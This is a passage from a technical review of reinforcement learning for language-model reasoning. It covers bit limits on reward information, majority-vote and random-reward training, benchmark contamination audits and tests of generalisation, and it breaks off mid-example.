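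The AI company Thinking Machines, in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), used the one-bit limit to predict that reinforcement learning needs to change very little in a model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the model's parameters and trains a small add-on. The company trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, which provide at most 320,000 bits at one bit per rollout. The smallest standard LoRA for this model has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information, and training it worked as well as training the whole model.

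Even 320,000 bits is too high, because rollouts on the same problem share one answer key. If a group's rollouts end in $M$ different answers, the key can match one of them or none, so there are $M+1$ possible outcomes and the rewards give at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits. In the earlier toy problem, where eight rollouts gave seven different answers, the limit is 3 bits instead of 8. For 32 rollouts it is about 5 bits, so the rewards in the company's run gave at most about 50,000 bits about its answer keys.

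Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller add-on in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions gave only 83%. Their explanation is that imitation has to fit every word of a solution, relevant or not, while in reinforcement learning, features unrelated to the reward cancel out over many rollouts.

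Some of that 15-point gain probably comes from formatting, because a table in the same paper, with baselines from another team's evaluation, gives the untrained model 88.2% on the same benchmark. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average score across six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%.

The one-bit limit is more severe when measured per unit of computation, because a model may write many tokens for each reward. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model gets about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets one reward, and an agent on a long task may write a million. Per unit of computation, the most such an agent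 can learn from rewards is roughly a millionth of what it can learn from text. Ord adds that these figures are upper limits, that partial credit could raise them, and that some bits are worth more than others.

### What counting bits leaves out

The wind-pressure problem shows that counting bits explains little of what a model gains from training. Before training, the model gave the labelled answer, 12.8, in 6.3% of its attempts, so learning that this was the expected answer provided $-\log_2 0.063 \approx 4$ bits. The label could not provide more than that, even when used to score 2 million rollouts. Yet training on this one problem roughly doubled the model's average benchmark score, and only part of that rise came from better formatting.

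A majority vote provides no information about the answer key, since it depends only on the model's own answers. Models trained on these votes still improve, at least for a while. So the number of bits a reward provides about the key can't be an upper limit on how much a model improves.

Most of what the model uses comes from sources other than the reward. The problem's text gives it a physical relation and several numbers, and pretraining has already taught it algebra. The model also does a lot of computation, which can turn information it already has into skill without adding new information. AlphaZero learned from game rules that fit on a few pages by working out their consequences over millions of games.

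The few bits in a reward are also exactly about what the developer wants. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative blog post, argues that most of the information in pretraining is about details of wording that don't affect whether a solution succeeds. Its main evidence, for which it cites no experiment, is that models improve less from imitating their own successful solutions, which gives them a signal on every token, than from rewards. Its account does explain why a strong base model can improve within ten steps of reinforcement learning, since the model needs only a small change in a known direction. It also explains why nobody teaches a model English this way, since that would take far more information than rewards can supply.

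The limit also applies only when each rollout gets a single right-or-wrong reward. Rewarding every token can provide information in proportion to the length of the response, and on-policy distillation gets this kind of per-token signal from its teacher.

### Answers the model never samples

GRPO can reinforce a right answer only if one turns up among the rollouts. The chance that $N$ rollouts contain at least one success is

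$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a model succeeds on 0.1% of its attempts, eight rollouts have a 0.8% chance of including at least one success, and 1,024 rollouts have a 64% chance. Success rates this low can easily occur on long tasks. *E3-TIR* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must make ten correct tool calls in a row. If it gets each one right half the time, it completes the task in about one attempt in a thousand.

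Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO team's problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The share of problems on which every rollout failed reached nearly 95% early in training and was still around 20% late in training. A problem with a 1% success rate would need 229 rollouts for a 90% chance of at least one success and one failure. Li and colleagues therefore moved rollouts from easy problems to hard ones, giving some as many as 93. This raised average scores by 2 to 4 points without increasing the total number of rollouts.

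A model that fails a problem eight times may still be able to solve it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) calculates that at a success rate of 5%, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time, yet 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts. During training without labels, the model solved about 65% of them at least once. Extra attempts would account for some of these successes without any learning, since a model with a 1% success rate on a problem has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries.

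If a model never succeeds at a task, more sophisticated algorithms seem to help little. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a path-finding task that the base model never solved, including two that estimate the value of partial solutions. None learned anything, even when those two ran about five times longer. All four succeeded on an easier version that the base model solved about 20% of the time.

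### How many successes are enough

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied actions that occur sometimes, but not often. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew exactly how often each action appeared in the training data. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes fails by bad luck. Occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. After the key fails twice, the hammer is more likely to work, and the researchers varied how often players in the training games switched to it.

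When the switch appeared in one of every 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in one of every 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did. Training made the switch rarer still in those runs, because it kept rewarding the key. But with four or eight times as many rollouts, 15 of 20 runs learned the one-in-232 switch. The odds of learning the action therefore depended on both its rarity and the number of rollouts.

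The best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout would switch and win, which the researchers could calculate before training. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch at about 10 such groups, a 50% chance at about 35 and a 90% chance at about 80. Extra successes within a group added little. With the same total of 102,400 rollouts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16 rollouts, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

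If the threshold of 35 applied at a success rate of 0.1%, groups of eight would reach it after about 35,000 rollouts and groups of 1,024 after about 56,000. A large group is more likely to contain a success, but it uses a fixed number of rollouts less efficiently. The threshold of 35 is specific to these games, though, and it varied with the learning rate and the optimizer.

Seeing the same problems again worked at least as well as seeing new ones. Repeating 400 problems eight times each raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 10 out of 10, though it also meant eight times as many rollouts. When the researchers held the number of groups fixed, runs with fewer problems and more repetition did better, apparently because the model's chance of success on a problem grew as it practised. This fits the finding that one problem can be enough for training if the model attempts it often.

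Learning also spread beyond the actions that had earned rewards. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools on none of the nine test obstacles, and in 53 it learned to switch on all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure. So a model can learn to give an answer it has never sampled if it has sampled the underlying skill elsewhere. However, these models had at most 85 million parameters, and every obstacle in their world worked the same way. Skills are less likely to transfer this cleanly in mathematics.

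### What a majority vote does to one problem

Training on majority votes moves probability towards the answer the model already gives most often. He and colleagues work out by how much, for an update that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Let $b$ be the strength of the penalty, $p$ the probability of the majority answer before the update and $p'$ its probability afterwards. Solutions with the same final answer earn the same reward, so the best update leaves their relative probabilities alone and only has to choose $p'$. It maximises

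$$p' - b\left[\,p'\ln\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward and the bracket is the KL divergence from the reference model. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/b}\,\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\text{or}\qquad p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/b}}{p\,e^{1/b}+1-p}$$

Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/b}$. With $b = 1$, a majority answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64 after one update, 0.83 after two, and 0.93 after three.

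The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. If the answer at 0.40 is right, the model's accuracy on this problem more than doubles in three rounds. If it is wrong, the probability of a right answer that starts at 0.30 falls to 0.18, then 0.08, then 0.03.

The probability keeps rising because each round uses the current model as its new reference. If the original model stayed as the reference, the probability would stop at 0.64. A penalty of $b = 1$ is also far stronger than usual. Morris and colleagues used 0.001 for their harder problems, and with that penalty a single full update would put practically all the probability on the majority answer. Real training is gradual mainly because each gradient step makes only a small part of the full update.

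He and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to certainty, under two assumptions:

- **Majority stability:** the vote picks the same answer in every round.
- **Effective learning:** every update raises that answer's probability.

The probability of the initial majority answer then converges to 1, and the gap eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. Solutions that reach the majority answer keep their original proportions relative to one another.

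The second assumption is too weak as stated, since a probability can keep rising forever and still level off at 0.5. The proof in the appendix requires each update to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. The theorem's convergence rate, $e^{-1/b}$, holds only if every update covers the full distance. With $b = 1$, full updates would eventually cut the error by 63% per round, but updates that cover a tenth of the distance would cut it by about 6%.

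To test the theorem, the researchers trained a model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the rollouts rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. Training can reinforce a wrong majority answer in the same way. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model whose votes on AIME 2025 were nearly all wrong. Its agreement with itself approached 100% while its accuracy fell to zero.

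Votes over eight rollouts, which He and colleagues used in most of their experiments, are much less stable. In one of the four test problems, the most common answer initially appeared in 6.6% of rollouts. There is a 58% chance that none of eight rollouts would give that answer, in which case another answer would win the vote. Yang and colleagues avoid assuming a stable vote in their simplified two-answer case by averaging over every possible outcome of the vote.

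The theorem covers only the majority-vote reward. He et al. only sketch a similar argument for the entropy and probability rewards, and they leave self-certainty for separate analysis. Their broader conclusion, that all intrinsic rewards concentrate probability on answers that were already likely, therefore rests partly on experiments.

### Problems that share the same weights

If the theorem held separately for every problem in a training set, a model's final accuracy on the set would equal the accuracy of its initial majority answers. The gain could still be large, because a model that initially gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time, and each wrong answer less often, could end up answering it correctly every time.

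But a model can do better than that, as the small one did in Zuo and colleagues' AMC experiment, where it finished more than 20 points above the 16-answer vote. Such a vote is a noisy measure of the model's most likely answer, but a gap that large suggests that many majority answers changed from wrong to right during training, so majority stability must have failed on those problems.

It can fail because all the problems share one set of parameters, so training on one problem can change the model's answers to others. This couldn't happen in the four-problem test, where each model trained on a single problem. In ordinary batches, Wilson and colleagues found that nearly all the change in a problem's answers comes from training on other problems. That training can make the majority answer more or less likely, whichever answer the problem's own vote rewards, so effective learning isn't guaranteed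 either.

A made-up example shows how this can correct a mistake without a label. Suppose a model works carefully half the time and hastily the other half, on every problem. On most problems, careful work reaches the majority answer more often, so training on votes makes the model more careful. On one hard problem, the two ways of working give these results:

| | Right answer | Most common wrong answer |
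|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 60% | 10% |
| Hasty work | 10% | 70% |
| Half careful, half hasty | 35% | 40% |
| 80% careful, 20% hasty | 50% | 22% |

At first the vote on this problem picks a wrong answer, and the problem's own reward favours hasty work. If training on the other problems leads the model to work carefully 80% of the time, the right answer wins the vote, and from then on this problem's reward also favours careful work. The model's accuracy on this problem has risen from 35% to 50% because it uses its better method more often. It has learned no new mathematics, and nobody has given it the answer.

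The same mechanism can spread errors. If hasty work produced more agreement on most problems, training would make the model hastier everywhere, including on problems it used to get right. Wilson and colleagues found that updates from votes closely match updates from true labels, but this result applies only to the next training step, and the theorem covers only the end result of many steps on one problem. Neither shows what happens over a long run on many problems. Small errors can accumulate in such a run, and in the experiments so far, training on votes has usually ended in collapse.

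## Audits of whether the gains are real

Random rewards are a useful control because, unlike a majority vote or a confidence score, they do not tend to favour right answers. If they raise a model's test scores nearly as much as true labels do, most of the gain must come from something other than the labels.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the reward.

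| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | the correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| One problem | the correct answer to a single problem | +26.0 |
| Wrong labels | a particular wrong answer that the untrained model favours | +24.1 |
| Random | winning a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | any answer in a box | +13.8 |

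The coin-toss reward produced almost three quarters of the gain from true labels. Training with true labels gained only 7.7 points more than the coin-toss reward and only 4.6 more than training on a single problem. The wrong-label reward is a less clean control, because Shao and colleagues needed the answer key to find problems whose majority answers were wrong. Many of those answers were also close to the right ones, so rewarding them still reinforced reasoning that was mostly sound.

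On AIME 2024, random and wrong-label rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true labels. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study, rewards other than true labels changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each question on the 30-question exam is worth 3.3 points, so these figures are noisy, but we would expect smaller gains on the 2025 exam if the model had already seen the 2024 one.

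Models from other families gained little or got worse. On OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, only true labels produced a large gain. Shao and colleagues also tried two other methods on ten models, training on a single problem and training on test questions labeled by majority vote. Both methods consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did nothing for the others.

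One reason is specific to Qwen2.5-Math. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

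Code explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward for boxed answers stopped helping, but wrong labels still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Unlike the other rewards, true labels first made code more common, then less common as the model got better at solving problems without it.

### How a coin toss can favour one habit

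Random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping upsets this balance. For a token with probability 0.9, the upper limit of 1.2 times the old probability is 1.08, so it never blocks an increase, but the lower limit, usually 0.8 times, stops decreases at 0.72. Common tokens therefore tend to become more common, which reinforces the model's most frequent behaviors.

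When the researchers removed the clip, the model did not improve over 650 steps in their main runs. With other random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), some runs without the clip improved and others got worse. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was initially more likely, while REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, did not.

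*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. It argues that random rewards do less harm to a more accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by mistake.

The choice of training prompts matters too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on 100 mathematics problems and reproduced the gains. Random rewards on 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts barely changed its MATH score and lowered its AMC score. The two sets differ in both size and subject, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters.

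Training with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems cut a version of OLMo 3 from 86% to about 32% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model had already learned from worked examples. Its scores on general knowledge and instruction-following fell by only two or three points. Clay and colleagues explain both results as sharpening. But a model that scores 86% usually favours the right answer, so sharpening alone should not have lowered its accuracy this much.

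### Training on entropy alone

Wang and colleagues removed the reward and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on the entropy term. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. They also report improvements for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

This term raises entropy, while confidence rewards such as RENT lower it. Both improve scores, so the change in entropy can't be the direct cause of better performance in mathematics.

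More likely, the untrained model's responses were so flawed that several different changes could help. Many responses ended in repetition or never reached a boxed answer, and a little extra randomness can break a loop of repeated text. Lowering entropy instead strengthens the model's most common behaviour, which was to finish and box an answer. The final score of 63.4% fits this explanation because it is close to the 65.0% that the same model reached with the format reward. If so, neither method should keep helping once the model reliably finishes its answers.

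### Weak baselines

If the untrained model scores badly for reasons unrelated to mathematics, training will seem to achieve more than it does. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compared the starting scores reported in seven popular papers, including the one-problem study and *Spurious Rewards*, with figures from Qwen's developers and from a standardised re-evaluation. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in several the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly evaluated.

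Chandak and colleagues put Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score on MATH-500 at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. Measured from the higher score, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from true labels shrinks from 29.1 to 14.2. Training with the format reward lowers the score by about a point.

This correction may be too harsh. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models, so the "before" and "after" scores come from different set-ups. A better prompt or a more lenient answer parser might have raised the trained models' scores as well. They acknowledge that some of their comparisons are between a model given worked examples in its prompt and one given none. They reply that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training.

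The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that the results hold across several prompts. It also describes an experiment that supports the critics more than the team. Putting lorem ipsum placeholder text before each question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found another easy improvement, which is to remove the official chat template, a fixed wrapper that marks whose turn it is to speak. The untrained model does much worse with the template, and most of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the score it gets without one.

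So most of the gain from random rewards on this benchmark is available without training. But training on true labels brought the model to 78.5%, almost ten points above the 68.8% it reached with placeholder text.

### Contamination

A better prompt can make a model's score jump without new learning, but that doesn't explain where the right answers come from. Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the test questions during pretraining, so they gave each model the first 60% of a question and checked whether it could write the rest word for word.

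| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

In one example, the prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the real question with "$2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power?" and correctly answered 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions but only 2.0% of the truncated LiveMathBench questions. This gap is hard to explain unless the model had seen the MATH-500 questions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that its own training problems don't appear among Qwen's listed sources, but this doesn't address leaked test questions.

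Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, such as a chain of ten operations on fractions and squares. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with different rewards. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, taking it beyond the best it could do in 16 attempts before training. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

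They conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the gains from random rewards. The evidence for contamination is strong on MATH-500, but it doesn't justify ruling out mathematical ability. Long decimal arithmetic is a different kind of task from competition mathematics as well as a new one, and a model may have less unused skill in it for training to bring out.

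Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text surprising:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log P(y_t)\right)$$

During training on wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. The model was assigning higher probability to the answers but getting worse at predicting the questions. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

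To find which of the model's layers the change takes effect in, Yan and colleagues copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time. Copying it at layers 18 to 20 restored much of the trained model's accuracy, but copying it from layer 21 onwards worked far less well. They interpret this as the middle layers retrieving a stored answer and the later ones adapting to it. Adjusting the activity of particular neurons in this pathway could raise or lower scores on contaminated benchmarks.

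The neuron experiments show that the pathway matters for the gains, but they are weaker evidence that it stores memorised answers. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions it got right because it now finished its solution. They also used MinervaMath as a contaminated benchmark, although Qwen could complete almost none of its questions in Wu and colleagues' test. On LiveMathBench, their uncontaminated control, scores rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards. Yan and colleagues suggest that better formatting or existing ability explains those gains.

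They found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, so switching to the newer Qwen models doesn't remove the problem. Part of that model's 20-point gain on AIME 2024 from training on majority votes may be recall.

### Random rewards on new problems

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found large gains from random rewards on problems that no model could have memorised. They used OLMo 2 because its developers released copies of the 7-billion-parameter model saved throughout its training. These copies cover pretraining, mostly on web text, and mid-training, a later phase on selected, more task-focused text.

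The researchers generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and kept 200 for testing. They trained 37 checkpoints for 500 steps each, with four rollouts on one problem per step. Each checkpoint had four runs with correct rewards and eight with coin tosses. They describe three stages:

- **Dormant:** after 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward helped. The average gains were 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
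- **Receptive:** at the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random ones 4.3.
- **Autodidactic (self-taught):** after another 5 billion tokens, now of mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, from a start of 13.5%.

A checkpoint's score before reinforcement learning poorly predicted how much it would improve. Two checkpoints, taken at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, both started at 3.5%. With correct rewards, the best run from the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5%, while the best run from the later one reached 55%.

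Mao and colleagues call the missing quantity reachability, meaning how far training can take a model under stated limits. For a starting model $\theta_0$ and a training budget $B$, they define it as

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\right]$$

Here $J$ is the test score, $\mathfrak{A}$ is the set of allowed training methods, and the expectation averages over the random choices in a run. Reachability is the best average score any allowed method can achieve. To study what a model can do without being told which answers are right, the paper restricts $\mathfrak{A}$ to methods that never use correctness, whether to reward rollouts, decide when to stop or choose between runs. Random-reward training qualifies, so its average gain is a lower bound on the best average gain such methods can achieve.

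### The average run and the best run

The definition uses averages, but several of the most striking figures come from the best run. The table shows both.

| OLMo 2 checkpoint | Reward | Runs | Start | Average after training | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 billion tokens | correct | 4 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| 839 billion tokens | correct | 4 | 3.5% | 31.1% | 55.0% |
| End of pretraining | random | 8 | 2.5% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
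| 5 billion into mid-training | random | 8 | 13.5% | 40.3% | 77.5% |
| 50 billion into mid-training | random | 8 | 20.5% | 13.8% | 23.5% |
| Same checkpoint, with 24 more runs | random | 32 | 20.5% | 14.0% | 78.0% |

The contrast between the two checkpoints at 3.5% remains after averaging. The case for random rewards is much weaker. In the last two rows, the extra runs raised the best score from 23.5% to 78.0%, but the average was still well below the starting score. Of the 32 runs, 3 gained more than ten points and 15 ended at 5% or lower.

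Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded ten points at only three. The average over all 96 runs was about +3.7 points, no better than the 4.3 at the end of pretraining. Results were more spread out in mid-training, where 15 of the 96 runs ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 from pretraining. The claim that random rewards help only once mid-training begins is therefore true of the luckiest runs but not of the typical one.

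This is the expected behavior of a random walk. Mao and colleagues prove that the raw update from fair coin tosses is zero on average but still varies from step to step, so each run wanders. A run that starts at 13.5% can fall by at most 13.5 points but can rise by as much as 86.5.

Without labels, nobody can tell which run was lucky. Choosing the best of $N$ runs provides at most $\log_2 N$ bits about the right answers, which is 3 bits for 8 runs. Mao and colleagues point out that even one bit can separate an excellent run from a useless one. A handful of labelled problems would probably be enough to pick out a run at 78% from others near 14%. But anyone with those labels could use them in the reward instead, and most runs from the mid-training checkpoints reached nearly 100% with correct rewards.

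The gap between the average and best runs was just as wide on another task, answering questions about invented people and cities. Random rewards lowered the average score at all four mid-training checkpoints, by 7 to 37 points, but the best run at three of them reached about 80%.

### The same rollouts for two models

*Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that random rewards work by leaving already accurate models unharmed. If so, two models trained on the same answers with the same random rewards should respond alike. Mao and colleagues tested this with two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They generated a set of rollouts from each checkpoint, then trained both checkpoints on each set, with 16 runs per combination.

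| Rollouts from | Model trained | Start | Average gain | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training model gained more on average from both sets, so something about the model seems to matter as well as the rollouts. These runs had no clip, so the clip can't be necessary for a gain.

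The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. When both models trained on the pretraining model's rollouts, the mid-training model gained more in only 6 of 16 pairs of runs, and the run that reached 80% accounts for most of its higher average. Only one of six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that, with these same rollouts, the mid-training model's score changed by a larger amount, whether up or down.

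The scoring program causes a bigger problem. The pretraining model often answered a question and then invented another, and the program could score a number from the invented one instead. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the next "Question:", the pretraining model's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, overtaking the mid-training model's, which rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%. On this measure, random-reward training lowered the pretraining model's score to between 21% and 29% and raised the mid-training model's to between 38% and 39%. The mid-training model thus ended up near the pretraining model's starting score, so its training may partly have recovered ability that mid-training had hidden. The same scoring problem could mask a difference between the two checkpoints that started at 3.5%.

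Learning the requested answer format doesn't explain these gains. Mao and colleagues also scored the 15 high-scoring random-reward runs with a strict program that accepted only answers on a properly marked line. All 15 fell below 50%, and 11 fell to zero, because the models stopped using the requested format even as they gave more correct answers.

### What contamination can and cannot explain

Mao and colleagues are right that leaked answers don't explain every gain from random rewards, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that a program has just generated. But OLMo 2's mid-training data included the GSM8K training problems and other material in the same style, so the model had already practised this kind of problem. Random updates sometimes made it use that practice.

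The instructions in the prompt mattered more than the problems themselves. At the last mid-training checkpoint, the researchers replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, although the average fell to 17.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run ended above 23%. Half of the runs with the instruction moved up or down by more than ten points, compared with none of the runs without it. Neither training set contained any mathematics, so any improvement had to come from skills the model already had.

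Wu and colleagues' experiment with new problems conflicts with this less than it seems to. They found that random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and the same was true of the average run at most of Mao and colleagues' checkpoints. Shao and colleagues similarly found that spurious rewards did not improve the finished OLMo 2.

Qwen2.5-Math is unusual in that its gains on MATH-500 were consistent. Shao and colleagues varied the chance of a reward from 0.1% to 70%, and every setting eventually added 15 to 20 points. Leaked questions, a useful coding habit and a prompt that lowered the untrained model's score all contributed to these gains. The February 2026 revision of their paper says that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes conflicting results about single examples and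 inaccurate rewards to how well the model already suits the task.

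## Tests of whether the gains carry over to other tasks

A gain that holds up under the audits may still be narrow. The evidence that training improves a model's performance is good for new problems of the type it practised, mixed for harder problems and other subjects, and almost absent for long tasks that involve tools such as a search engine. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

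### New problems of the same type

Several experiments already described pass this test. Simonds and Yoshiyama's 3-billion-parameter model solved integrals it had never practised, and Wu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model got better at newly generated arithmetic problems when its rewards were correct.

Pang and Wang (2026) ran another clean test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. They gave the model the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with one output, and asked for two different inputs that produce that output. After training on 18 functions, the model scored about 90% on six it had never seen.

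A gain on new problems doesn't show that the labels were accurate, though. A model that He and colleagues trained on votes that were nearly all wrong also improved on unseen competition problems.

### New ability or better use of old ability

A model that solves more problems after training may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by comparing pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after RLVR. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly made the models better at finding solutions that the base models could already find.

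Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that the training had been too short and too narrow. They trained for longer on a broader mix of tasks and reported that their model beat its base model over a wide range of $k$, including on some tasks where the base model failed every time. In 2026, research moved towards invented tasks, where researchers know what the model has practised. Yuan and colleagues (2026) used made-up string functions, and Pang and Wang cite their work as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a general skill of composing functions. These results don't have to conflict with Yue and colleagues', since a short run on one subject may only make a model more reliable at what it can already do, while a long and varied run may teach it new skills.

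Pass@k is also a less reliable test of what a base model can solve than this debate suggests. A base model that solves a problem in 0.1% of its attempts has only a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so about three quarters of such problems would seem beyond its ability. If training then raised the success rate to 50%, the model would seem to have gained a new ability, although it could sometimes solve the problem before.

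Conversely, a high pass@k at large $k$ doesn't show that a model can solve a problem unless somebody reads the reasoning, because the model may have guessed the answer. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses at random is also right 0.1% of the time and has a 23% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include a correct one 99% of the time.

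As a model's answers become less varied during training, it can start solving some problems and stop solving others, and a benchmark's average pass@k shows only the net effect. If the base model scores higher at large $k$, the trained model has lost some coverage, but it may still have learned to solve problems that the base model can't.

On long tasks, the distinction between better use of old ability and new ability starts to blur, because better use of old ability can greatly change what a model is good for. The agent described earlier needs ten correct tool calls in a row and gets each one right half the time. If training raised its success on each call to 95%, it would finish 60% of its tasks instead of almost none, without learning to make any call it couldn't make before.

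### Harder problems

Pang and Wang's model did very well on unseen functions but much worse when the problems also got harder. In training, outputs had four to six digits and the model had to find two inputs. The researchers made this harder in four ways: they asked for three to six inputs, lengthened the outputs to between six and ten digits, did both, and used functions whose output differs in length from the input. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model only had to find more inputs, but fell to 6% on the functions that change the length.

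A made-up function shows what went wrong. Suppose it replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, so that 738 becomes 233. There are two ways to work backwards from 233:

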